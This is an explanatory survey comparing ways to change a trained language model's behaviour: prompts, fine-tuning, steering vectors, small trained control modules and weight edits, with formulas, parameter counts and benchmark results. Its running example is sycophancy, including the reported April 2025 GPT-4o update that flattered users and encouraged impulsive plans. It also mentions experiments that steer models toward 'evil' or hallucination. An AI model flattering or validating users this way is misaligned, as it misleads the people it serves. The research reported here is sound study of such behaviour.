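# Small learned control modules for large models, compared with steering vectors, weight edits and fine-tuning

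## The ways to change a trained model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The trained model still has some unwanted habits. Developers can change its behaviour by rewording the input, retraining the model, editing its stored numbers directly, or altering the numbers it computes while it runs. A control module is a small trained part that developers add to the model to change its behaviour without changing its stored numbers.

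Flattery is a convenient example because it has already been a problem at scale. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It praised users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to the combined effect of several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt, the standing instruction it places before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours.

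### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3, for example, has 96. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, so that the vector for the word "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small ordinary neural network, then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

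Each sublayer computes a result from the vector it receives and adds that result back to the vector (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). At any depth, the running vector, called the residual stream, is therefore the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, which is why a vector added at a middle layer can still change the model's answer.

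Most of what follows depends on the difference between weights and activations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The developer stores them in a file, and they are the same for every user and every question. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they change with each new input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses the analogy of a landscape in which fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point, and steering pushes the traveller off the path partway.

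### Five ways to make a model flatter less

**Prompting** takes the least effort. The developer places an instruction such as "point out mistakes plainly and do not praise the user" before the user's message. The GPT-4o case shows that a prompt can also make behaviour worse. Willison (2025) compared the system prompts from before and after OpenAI's first fix and found that the earlier one told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". Willison blamed that prompt for the flattery, whereas OpenAI later attributed it mainly to training. The two explanations are compatible, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* OpenAI promised to work on both training and prompts. Ostermann and colleagues note that a prompt's effect varies with its phrasing, and Wu (2025) points out in *On representation steering* that a hostile user can override or dilute an instruction meant to suppress a behaviour.

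**Full fine-tuning** continues training the whole model. The developer collects examples of candid replies, or sets up a reward that favours them, and the training procedure then adjusts every weight, producing a second complete model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the drawback with GPT-3, for which each fine-tuned version adds another 175 billion weights to store and serve. Fine-tuning can also erode abilities that the new examples do not exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

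A **steering vector** acts on activations. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, use a typical recipe:

1. Write prompts that elicit the trait (here sycophancy) and prompts that suppress it, and let the model answer both sets.
2. Have another language model discard answers that are incoherent or fail to show the intended behaviour.
3. Run the model over the remaining prompts and answers, and average the activations at a chosen layer over the tokens of each answer, then over all answers in each set.
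4. Subtract the second average from the first.

The result is a difference-in-means vector. Subtracting a multiple of it from the residual stream while the model generates replies should make them less flattering. This method needs no training, although developers can also find a steering vector by training it. It assumes that the behaviour corresponds to a usable direction in the model's activations, which is not guaranteed. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports failing to find one for giving in when the user pushes back, a behaviour closely related to flattery, and warns that vectors built from the usual small sets of examples can overfit.

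A **control module** is a small trained component that works inside a frozen model. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such modules, distinguishes the model's pretrained parameters, which stay fixed, from the small set that training adjusts. To reduce flattery, a developer runs conversations with candid replies through the model with the module in place, measures the probability the model gives to those replies, and adjusts only the module's parameters to raise it. The module may add a fixed vector to the residual stream, or it may compute its change from the activations it receives. A module that computes its change can act differently when a user is seeking praise than when a user is asking for a recipe.

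A **weight edit** changes the stored weights directly. Perin and colleagues convert the steering vector for sycophancy, without training, into a change to the matrices that the attention sublayers use to write to the residual stream. Subtracting this change lowers sycophancy, and adding it raises it. The edit is permanent and the edited model runs on ordinary software, whereas a steering vector needs code that intervenes during every run.

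| Way | What the developer stores | What training adjusts | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A piece of text | Nothing | Delete the text |
| Full fine-tuning | A complete new set of weights | All weights | Load the old weights |
| Steering vector | One vector per chosen layer | Nothing, or the vector | Stop adding it |
| Control module | A small file of extra parameters | Only those parameters | Detach the module |
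| Weight edit | Changed weights, or the change by itself | Often nothing | Subtract the change or load the old weights |

The rows overlap somewhat. A trained steering vector is also the simplest kind of control module. Some modules can be merged into the weights, after which they behave like a weight edit and can only be switched off by undoing the merge. The meaning of "training-free" also varies. *WAQS* (2026), a paper on folding steering into weights, applies the term to edits made with task vectors, which are differences between fine-tuned and original weights. Perin and colleagues object that someone must first do the fine-tuning.

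### A short history

These methods arrived within about five years. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) added bottleneck adapters to Google's earlier language model BERT. A bottleneck adapter is a small network that compresses the vector to a few numbers and expands it again. With the original network frozen, the adapters came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. In 2021 Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to existing weights and, unlike adapters, adds no delay when the model runs. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that developers could shift a model's behaviour by adding task vectors to it or negating them. ROME and MEMIT (2022 to 2023) rewrote individual facts by locating and overwriting the weights responsible for them.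 Activation steering of language models took its present form in 2023, when Turner and colleagues computed vectors from contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", though Ostermann and colleagues trace the idea to a single "sentiment neuron" that researchers manipulated in 2017. *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) combined low-rank training with activation steering by training small low-rank changes that act on activations and leave the weights alone.

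### Three measures

**Target efficacy** is how strongly the wanted behaviour appears in the output. To measure it for flattery, a researcher would ask the model questions that invite flattery and have a judge, usually another language model, score the replies. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores replies from 0 to 2 for how clearly they express the target concept.

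**Side effects** are unintended changes in fluency, ability, safety or reliability. Yang and colleagues track eleven, covering fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, and how often the model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. They compare each score with the unmodified model's score on the same prompts, express the loss as a share of the test's range, and average the eleven losses. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of a test's range.

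**Generalisation** is how far the effect carries to inputs unlike those used to build the intervention. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares two kinds of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false facts and agreeing with a user's opinions. On a Llama model, the vector built from opinion examples changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the vector built from factual examples changed it by only 19. On a Gemma model the two vectors were about equally effective, so generalisation depends partly on the model.

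None of these measures means much without the others. For example, a judge that checks only for flattery would give a perfect score to a model that produces gibberish, because gibberish doesn't flatter anyone. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates preference from utility, using a restaurant review as an example. Preference is the model's leaning towards praise or complaint, and utility is whether the output is a readable review. Text such as "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" leans towards praise but has no utility because it isn't readable.

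The damage can also be less visible. In the comparison by Perin and colleagues, a method called contrastive weight steering cut Llama 3.1's hallucination score, which rates how much the model makes things up, from 97.53 to 3.26. The same edit cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.10% to 0.30%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 68.26% to 64.21%, so the damage would have seemed mild if MMLU had been the only test. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for safety. It examines a technique that adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait, and removes the vector afterwards. Earlier work had recommended the technique because MMLU scores held up, but Tang and colleagues found that it still changed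 which requests the model refused, by an amount that depended on the trait.

Tests of generalisation have to measure both an intervention's intended effect and its side effects. Yang and colleagues built interventions from English examples and tested them in four other languages. For most methods, the target concept appeared about as strongly as in English, but replies strayed further from the question. A method can also retain all of its English effect in another language and still be weak, if that effect was negligible to begin with. Yang and colleagues leave out methods whose effect in English is too small for the ratio between the two effects to be stable.

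### The steering factor

Most interventions on activations or weights have an adjustable strength, set by a steering factor that multiplies the intervention before it takes effect. A factor of zero leaves the model unchanged, a larger factor strengthens the intervention, and a negative one reverses its direction. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) treats two results as marks of a successful intervention: a steady response to changes in the steering factor, and a fall in sycophancy while factual accuracy holds. A developer can write a sterner prompt, but cannot scale its strength by a chosen number.

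Xu and colleagues varied the factor for steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuned weights, and the curves had much the same shape. Preference at first rises roughly in proportion to the factor, then flattens out. Utility is highest near zero and declines as the factor moves away from zero in either direction. So there is usually a range in which the behaviour changes with little loss of utility, and beyond it utility keeps falling while preference levels off. In the steering experiments of *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), more than 88% of responses remained valid at every strength up to 2.0, but at 4.0 the share fell below 68% for every type of question, so an apparent drop in flattery at 4.0 could be partly due to the model breaking down. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) had this problem with a Qwen model at a factor of 500, and avoided it by choosing the strength on a separate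 set of questions.

Strength factors are not directly comparable, because their scale depends on the method and on the length of the vector. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 5 for difference-in-means vectors and up to 500 for another method. Testing every method at the same factor would therefore be meaningless, but testing each at one favoured setting can also mislead. When Perin and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 to flatter, its sycophancy score was 92.06. A steering vector lowered this to 53.65, and their own weight edit lowered it to 14.62. However, they ran each method at the strength that had worked best for increasing the trait, with the sign reversed, and this may have been a poor setting for suppression with the steering vector. The weight edit also did better in a separate sweep over strengths at a single layer, which makes the ranking more credible, but the size of the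 gap remains uncertain.

Plotting a curve for each method avoids much of this. Yang and colleagues run every adjustable method through its range of factors and plot side effects against target efficacy. A reader can then see which method reaches a given level of the wanted behaviour with the fewest side effects. Prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning appear as single points in their tests because they ran each at only one strength. The curves also show effects that a single setting would hide. Some weak interventions slightly improved scores on unrelated tests, and in a follow-up on MMLU those gains vanished or became losses when the direction was reversed.

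## Modules that apply the same change to every input, and low-rank modules

A trained steering vector uses the same formula as a difference-in-means vector, but training chooses its numbers:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream for one token at the chosen layer, v is the vector, α is the steering factor, and h′ is what the next layer receives. Both h and v are lists of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. The term αv does not depend on h, so the module adds the same vector to every token it acts on.

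The output can still change more for some inputs than for others, because the later layers are nonlinear. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* that fixed vectors work well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. One explanation they offer is that a late vector has fewer nonlinear layers after it. At the last layer, a fixed vector can do little more than raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others. For example, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that a last-layer vector trained for mathematical reasoning acted mostly on the first token of the answer, where it made openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely.

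### Low-rank changes to activations

A low-rank module applies the same rule to every input, but it calculates its addition from h, so the addition varies. LoReFT, the main method in *ReFT*, overwrites part of the residual stream:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, where r is the rank. Its rows are perpendicular and have length one, so they define r separate directions in the residual stream. Rh gives the current values of h along those directions, and Wh + b gives the target values, where W is a second r × d matrix and b is a list of r numbers. Rᵀ (R with its rows and columns exchanged) turns the difference, Wh + b − Rh, into a list of d numbers that the module adds to h. The result, h′, has the values Wh + b along the chosen directions, and the rest of h is unchanged. Training adjusts R, W and b.

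Suppose a rank-1 module has learned a direction related to praise. If the current value along that direction is 5 and Wh + b is 2, the module subtracts 3 units of the direction. If the value is already 2, the module changes nothing. A fixed vector would subtract the same amount in both cases.

LoReFT's design comes from interpretability research. To test whether a model encodes a concept along certain directions, researchers run the model on two inputs and replace the first input's values along those directions with the second's. LoReFT learns to calculate the replacement values instead of taking them from a second input.

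*ReFT* also describes a simpler variant called DiReFT:

h′ = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are ordinary r × d matrices. Unlike LoReFT, DiReFT does not require perpendicular rows or subtract the current values, so it simply adds to them. It trains faster but was slightly less accurate in the paper's commonsense tests.

The bottleneck adapter has nearly the same form:

h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

Here W₁ is an r × d matrix that compresses h to r numbers, φ is a function applied to each of those numbers separately, and W₂ is a d × r matrix that expands them back to d numbers. If φ leaves the numbers unchanged, the adapter is DiReFT without b. With a nonlinear φ such as SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to almost zero, the adapter can change h substantially for some inputs and very little for others.

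Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, place such an adapter after every layer, whereas Houlsby and colleagues put theirs inside the layers. The choice of φ mattered little in Adila and colleagues' tests. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions and compared its replies with GPT-4 Turbo's, its win rate was 11.34% with the nonlinear adapter and 11.00% with the linear one, with a standard error of about half a percentage point on each.

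LoFiT and JoLA act on a smaller part of the model, modifying only some of the heads that work in parallel in an attention sublayer. JoLA learns during training where to intervene. Adila and colleagues list LoFiT at 0.001% of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B and JoLA at 0.003%.

### Low-rank changes to weights

LoRA changes the weight matrices inside the layers:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's own frozen matrices, which turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. For an input x the changed matrix gives Wx + B(Ax), so LoRA also compresses its input to r numbers and expands them again. Unlike an adapter on the residual stream, it does this separately for each weight matrix. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the module has no effect until training changes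 B. BA has the same shape as W, so developers can add BA to W after training, and can multiply BA by a steering factor first.

The size of a LoRA module depends on the size of the matrices it changes, and even at rank 1 it has millions of parameters in a large model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) avoids this limit with TinyLoRA. The method starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into a product of three matrices: W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and Σ holds the strength of each pair. TinyLoRA keeps only the r strongest pairs, which give the most compact description of what the matrix does.

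An earlier method called LoRA-XS freezes U, Σ and V and trains a small r × r matrix M between them, so that W′ = W + UΣMVᵀ. TinyLoRA goes further and builds M out of fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u:

W′ = W + UΣ(c₁P₁ + … + c_uP_u)Vᵀ

Training adjusts only the coefficients c₁ to c_u. Different weight matrices can share coefficients, and if they all share a single one, the module has one trained number. The update can only connect W's main input directions to its main output directions in new ways. Morris and colleagues use r = 2 because larger values made the results worse. They suspect that a few coefficients are harder to train when they control more directions.

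### Counting the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an MLP width of 14,336. A steering vector for one layer therefore has 4,096 parameters, and using one at every layer takes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters.

A rank-8 adapter has two matrices of 8 × 4,096 numbers, which is 65,536 per layer and 2,097,152 for all 32 layers. LoReFT and DiReFT have two matrices of the same size plus the r numbers in b. ReFT modules often act on only a few layers. A rank-4 LoReFT on four layers, with one set of parameters per layer, has 4 × (2 × 4 × 4,096 + 4) = 131,088 parameters, almost exactly as many as one steering vector at each of the 32 layers.

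For LoRA, a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs needs r × (d_in + d_out) parameters. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has seven such matrices, usually called projections. At rank 8 they need:

- 65,536 each for the query and output projections in the attention sublayer, which have 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs;
- 40,960 each for the key and value projections, which have only 1,024 outputs because groups of attention heads share them;
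- 147,456 each for the three MLP projections, which go between 4,096 and 14,336.

That makes 655,360 parameters per layer, ten times as many as the adapter has, and about two thirds of them belong to the MLP. The total for 32 layers is 20,971,520.

| Module | Trained parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, one coefficient per projection | 224 | 0.000003% |
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
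| Steering vector at every layer | 131,072 | 0.0016% |
| Rank-4 LoReFT on four layers | 131,088 | 0.0016% |
| Rank-8 adapter after every layer | 2,097,152 | 0.026% |
| Rank-8 LoRA on all seven projections | 20,971,520 | 0.26% |

Adila and colleagues give matching figures for this model, 0.26% for rank-8 LoRA and 0.02% for rank-8 ReFT at every layer. The parameter count doesn't show how much compute training takes, because every method still has to run the whole frozen model.

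### Training on example responses

The formula of a module doesn't determine how a developer trains it. The most common objective is to predict example responses. For flattery, the prompt x might be a user's weak poem with a request for an opinion, and the response y a candid reply. One training step goes as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and the example reply with the module in place.
2. At each position in the reply, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. It always sees the example's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else.
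3. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁). It is small when the model finds the example reply likely.
4. Backpropagation works out how a small change in each module parameter would alter the loss, and an optimiser adjusts those parameters to reduce it.

This needs little data. AxBench, which tests methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers, provides 72 such examples per concept, with replies written by GPT-4o-mini. The concepts are mostly topics, such as terms related to apple trees. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one is low.

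However, the examples contain only replies to imitate, so the loss does not directly penalize the flattering reply that the developer wants to prevent.

### Training on pairs of responses

Preference training uses pairs of replies, one with the wanted behaviour and one with its opposite. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation), a version of this training for steering vectors.

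Cao and colleagues started from a failure of difference-in-means vectors, which are often computed from multiple-choice questions by comparing the activations at the answer letters "A" and "B". They computed such a vector for wealth-seeking in a Llama-2 model, using a question about whether to keep buried gold secret. They then put the letter of the greedy answer into the prompt, added the vector and let the model continue. The model still advised against keeping the gold, so the activations at the answer letter had evidently not captured what makes it write a greedy reply.

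BiPO therefore trains the vector on the probabilities of complete replies. Call the wanted reply y⁺ and the unwanted one y⁻. Let p(y) be the probability of a reply from the unmodified model, and p_dv(y) its probability when the module adds dv to the residual stream, where d is now a sign, either +1 or −1. The loss is:

−log σ( dβ [ log(p_dv(y⁺) / p(y⁺)) − log(p_dv(y⁻) / p(y⁻)) ] )

Each step consists of four operations:

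1. Draw d at random, so that the module adds the vector half the time and subtracts it the other half.
2. For each reply, calculate how much the vector has raised or lowered its log-probability compared with the unmodified model.
3. Take the difference between the two replies and multiply it by dβ. The constant β controls how far the steered model may move from the original.
4. Put the result through σ, the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and take the negative logarithm.

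For example, suppose that adding the vector raises the log-probability of the candid reply by 2 and lowers that of the flattering reply by 1. With β = 0.1, the argument of σ is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55, compared with 0.69 for the vector of zeros where training starts. When d is −1, the loss falls only if subtracting the vector makes flattery more likely. At the start, both values of d push the vector in the same direction. Their effects begin to differ as the vector grows, and training then favours a vector that works both when added and when subtracted.

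Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* that the comparison with the unmodified model limits BiPO when the wanted reply is very unusual. For example, the unmodified model gives a tiny probability to a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, so a good steering vector has to change the model's behaviour a lot. Their alternative, RePS (reference-free preference steering), leaves out this comparison. Its loss has one part for adding the concept and one for suppressing it.

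For the first part, y⁺ is a reply that contains the concept and y⁻ an ordinary reply to the same instruction. With the vector in place, RePS calculates:

Δ⁺ = (w/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺) − (1/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻)

Dividing by |y|, the number of tokens in a reply, keeps long replies from dominating. The weight w is log p(y⁻) − log p(y⁺) in the unmodified model, with a minimum of 1. The less likely that model was to write the steered reply, the more the reply counts. RePS therefore still needs the original model to compute w, although it is called "reference-free".

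For the second part, RePS swaps the two replies and removes the vector's direction from the residual stream:

h′ = h − max(h·v, 0) v / ‖v‖²

Here h·v measures how far h points along v, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. If h·v is positive, the module deletes the component of h along v. Otherwise it leaves h unchanged. The ordinary reply should now be the more likely one, which gives a second difference, Δ⁻. The full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). For LoRA and ReFT, which have no single direction to delete, Wu and colleagues use negative steering factors in the second term.

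Wu and colleagues also vary the steering factor α during training, drawing it at random at each step from a fixed set. For the Gemma-2 models, the set is the even numbers from 2 to 20. The vector therefore has to work over a range of strengths. They report that this makes training considerably more stable, and they also sample the factor this way when training with the example-response objective.

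On AxBench, steering vectors at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.217 when trained with BiPO, 0.788 with example responses and 0.892 with RePS. The advantage of RePS over example responses is smaller on larger models, and LoReFT on Gemma-3-12B scored lower with RePS (0.651) than with example responses (0.714). BiPO's low score is weak evidence about how well it would reduce flattery. Wu and colleagues ran their own version of BiPO with its own set of factors, and most AxBench concepts are topics, while Cao and colleagues designed BiPO for traits such as power-seeking.

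Preference training also requires a second reply for every example, and it can increase the time to train one vector on Gemma-2-2B from about 1.5 minutes to 8, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning needs no example replies at all, only a way of scoring what the model writes. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer this way on mathematics problems:

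1. With the vectors in place, the model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it contains the correct answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training procedure adjusts the vectors to make the rewarded solutions more likely. In its simplest form, it multiplies the gradient of each solution's log-probability by its reward. GRPO, a widely used variant, compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so that solutions below the average become less likely.
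4. The model writes new solutions with the updated vectors, and the cycle repeats.

The vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 66% to 87% on GSM8K, matching full fine-tuning with the same rewards. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the necessary skills and that the vectors only amplified them. The result fits that view but doesn't prove it, because they assume that a fixed vector cannot create a new ability. Some of the gain may also come from the answer format. The version without instruction training started at only 1%, probably more because its answers weren't boxed than because it couldn't do school mathematics.

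Very small modules seem to learn better from rewards than from example solutions. Morris and colleagues used a module with 13 trained parameters to raise a Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by reinforcement learning, but only to 83% by training on example solutions. They attribute the difference to how much information the module has to absorb. An example solution contains many incidental choices of wording as well as the reasoning that matters, and the loss counts every token. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per solution, all of it relevant to the task.

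Cai and colleagues' experiments complicate this explanation. They also trained one vector per layer, but they trained the vectors to imitate a copy of the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. On most tasks this recovered more than 85% of the copy's gain, even when the training text came entirely from the copy. When the vectors imitated models trained in other ways, they did much worse and some runs collapsed. Imitation can therefore work with a tiny module if the target is close to what the model already does. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such targets, and that may matter as much as the reward signal itself.

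Image generators show a similar pattern. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports larger gains from reinforcement learning on steering vectors alone than from reinforcement learning on the model's weights. The vectors were worse at reproducing supervised fine-tuning. They recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness from LoRA modules that had learned the faces of six fictional people, and a LoRA of the same size as the vectors recovered more. This is presumably because a new face is further from what the model already produces than a better version of its usual pictures is.

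### Training the factor together with the vector

Steering vectors trained with the factor fixed at one, so that training determines the vector's length, perform badly on AxBench. Bao and colleagues list scores of 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B for such vectors trained on example responses, compared with 0.297 and 0.322 for difference-in-means vectors, which need no training. Searching for the best factor after training did not solve the problem, because the best value was usually still around one.

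Bao and colleagues' analysis of training suggests a mismatch of scale, though they do not isolate the cause. In a model of width 4,096, the standard starting values give each number in v a typical size of 1/√4,096, or 1/64, while they assume a typical size of about one for numbers in the residual stream. At a factor of one, the vector therefore changes the residual stream very little at first.

The vector v also grows slowly during training. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradients so that each number in v moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the gradient's size. The residual stream changes by α times that amount. With α = 1 and an ordinary learning rate, a short training run may end before the vector has much effect on the later layers. Multiplying the vector by a larger factor afterwards amplifies all of it, including any parts irrelevant to the concept.

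If this explanation is right, the problem is the combination of factor, learning rate and length of training. Other results support this interpretation. The reasoning vectors of Sinii and colleagues have no separate factor either, yet they work, with a vector at every layer and thousands of training problems. BiPO also trains with factors of only +1 and −1.

Wu and colleagues fix most of the problem by sampling the factor. Factors between 2 and 20 bring the length of αv close to that of the residual stream, and the scores rise to 0.663 and 0.788. But training then does not determine which factor to use in practice. For each vector, the developer has to generate hundreds of replies across 14 factors between 2 and 50 and have a judge score them.

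Bao and colleagues avoid the search by training α along with v. One training step changes their product by:

Δ(αv) = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

The first term is the effect of changing only the factor α, the second of changing only the vector v, and the third of changing both. Bao and colleagues require each term to stay moderate in size at any model width. If a term grew with width, training would become unstable, and if it shrank towards zero, either the factor or the vector would hardly learn. The learning rates of α and v must therefore be inversely proportional, and the initial sizes of α and v, relative to their own learning rates, must not grow with width.

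In practice, the numbers in v start at a typical size of 1/√d, and α starts at a constant times √d. For a width of 4,096 and a constant of 1, α starts at 64, so the numbers in αv have a typical size of one from the first step, like those in the residual stream. The learning rate is likewise proportional to √d for α and to 1/√d for v. The theory gives only these proportions, so the constants have to be found by grid search. The results are sensitive to these constants, and the best scores needed a starting constant above 1 and a higher learning rate for α than for v.

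With example responses, joint training scored higher than sampling followed by a search on all three models tested:

| Model | Fixed factor of one | Sampled factors, then search | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.072 | 0.663 | 0.736 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.024 | 0.788 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | not tested | 0.798 | 0.919 |

With a preference objective, the differences were smaller, and joint training scored slightly lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.886 against 0.892). The main benefit of joint training is that a new vector can be used as soon as training ends.

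However, joint training has to be tuned first, and it has five settings to tune instead of four. Trying four values of each would take up to 4⁵ − 4⁴ = 768 additional runs, once for each layer and model. Bao and colleagues divide this by the 14 factors that each search would have tried and conclude that the extra tuning is worthwhile after about 55 vectors. This assumes that a complete training run takes as much computation as testing one factor on a finished vector, so the estimate is probably too low. On the other hand, few developers would try every combination, which would reduce the number of additional runs.

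A trained factor may also harm the model's other abilities. The AxBench examples show the model how to include a concept but don't measure the effect on those abilities. When Bao and colleagues applied jointly trained vectors to every token, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on a short version of GSM8K fell from 79.0% to 10.7%. Reducing the factor to 80% or 50% of its trained value did not remove the conflict between preserving abilities and resisting prompts that try to suppress the concept. They had more success with vectors that act on only a few prompt tokens.

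## Modules whose effect depends on the input

A steering vector changes every token by the same amount, although most tokens have little to do with the target behaviour. Suppose a model is replying to a user's weak poem and has written "Your poem is". The next word largely determines whether the reply will flatter. If that word begins with the token "wonder", the following token, "ful", is almost certain, and pushing there can only disturb the spelling. A steering factor small enough to leave the rest of the text intact may be too small to change the deciding word.

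A prompt affects tokens much less evenly. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took replies that models had written under an instruction to flatter, ran each reply through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted one residual stream from the other at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction changed the residual stream strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The strong changes tended to fall at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery.

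A constant vector is a poor approximation of a shift that varies across tokens. If a prompt shifts one token's activation by 10 units along some direction and leaves nine others unchanged, the constant shift with the smallest squared error is the average, 1 unit, which is 9 units too small for the first token and 1 unit too large for each of the others.

LoReFT and the bottleneck adapter calculate their change from the residual stream at each token. The modules in this section adapt to the input in other ways. Some keep a fixed direction and vary only its strength, while others produce a new direction for each prompt or for each written description of a behaviour.

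### Gates that set the strength at each token

Heyman and Vandeputte treat the prompt's effect as something a small module can learn to reproduce. They call the result a prompt steering replacement (PSR):

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

The vector v gives the direction, as in ordinary steering. The gate, ReLU(w·h + b), sets the strength based on the current residual stream h. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the module does nothing at tokens where w·h + b is negative. At other tokens, the strength equals w·h + b.

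There is reason to expect h to contain enough information for this. A reply token receives information from an instruction only through attention, and how much it receives depends on how well a query computed from h matches a key computed from the instruction. The trained vector w can take the place of that key.

The module has 2d + 1 parameters per layer, where d is the model's width. For Llama-3.1-8B that is 8,193 for one layer and 262,176 for all 32. The formula is that of a rank-1 bottleneck adapter with a bias, so the main novelty is in the training:

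1. The model answers questions under an instruction that elicits the trait.
2. Judges score the replies, and the developer discards those that are incoherent or don't show the trait.
3. The frozen model processes each remaining reply after the instructed prompt, which gives the target activations.
4. The model processes the same reply after the plain prompt, with the module in place. Training adjusts w, b and v to reduce the squared difference from the target activations.

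The single-layer version sums this error over the module's layer and all later layers. The all-layer version puts a module at every layer and trains them together on the error at every layer. Training adds a penalty if the gate's outputs over a whole reply sum to less than 1, because a gate that is zero everywhere receives no gradient and stays at zero. Heyman and Vandeputte also tried the ordinary loss on example replies, which ignores the intermediate activations.

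The tests covered three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), and a judge scored how strongly each reply showed the trait. For a fair comparison, each steering factor was adjusted until the replies scored 80 out of 100 for coherence. On Llama-3.1-8B, a constant vector at one layer then gave a trait score of 89.0, and a gated vector gave 98.8. Both vectors were learned from the same prompted activations. The gate also raised the score on Llama-3.2-3B (from 79.3 to 91.1) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 71.6 to 83.3).

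The difference was much larger on formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. With a single-layer constant vector, Gemma-2-9B followed 13.4% of them, hardly more than the 11.4% it satisfied by chance. With the gated module, it followed 66.1%. Part of this difference may come from the setup, which fixed the steering factor at 1 for both methods. Constant vectors trained with a factor of 1 also did badly on AxBench. A gate can produce large strengths by itself, so it depends less on the factor.

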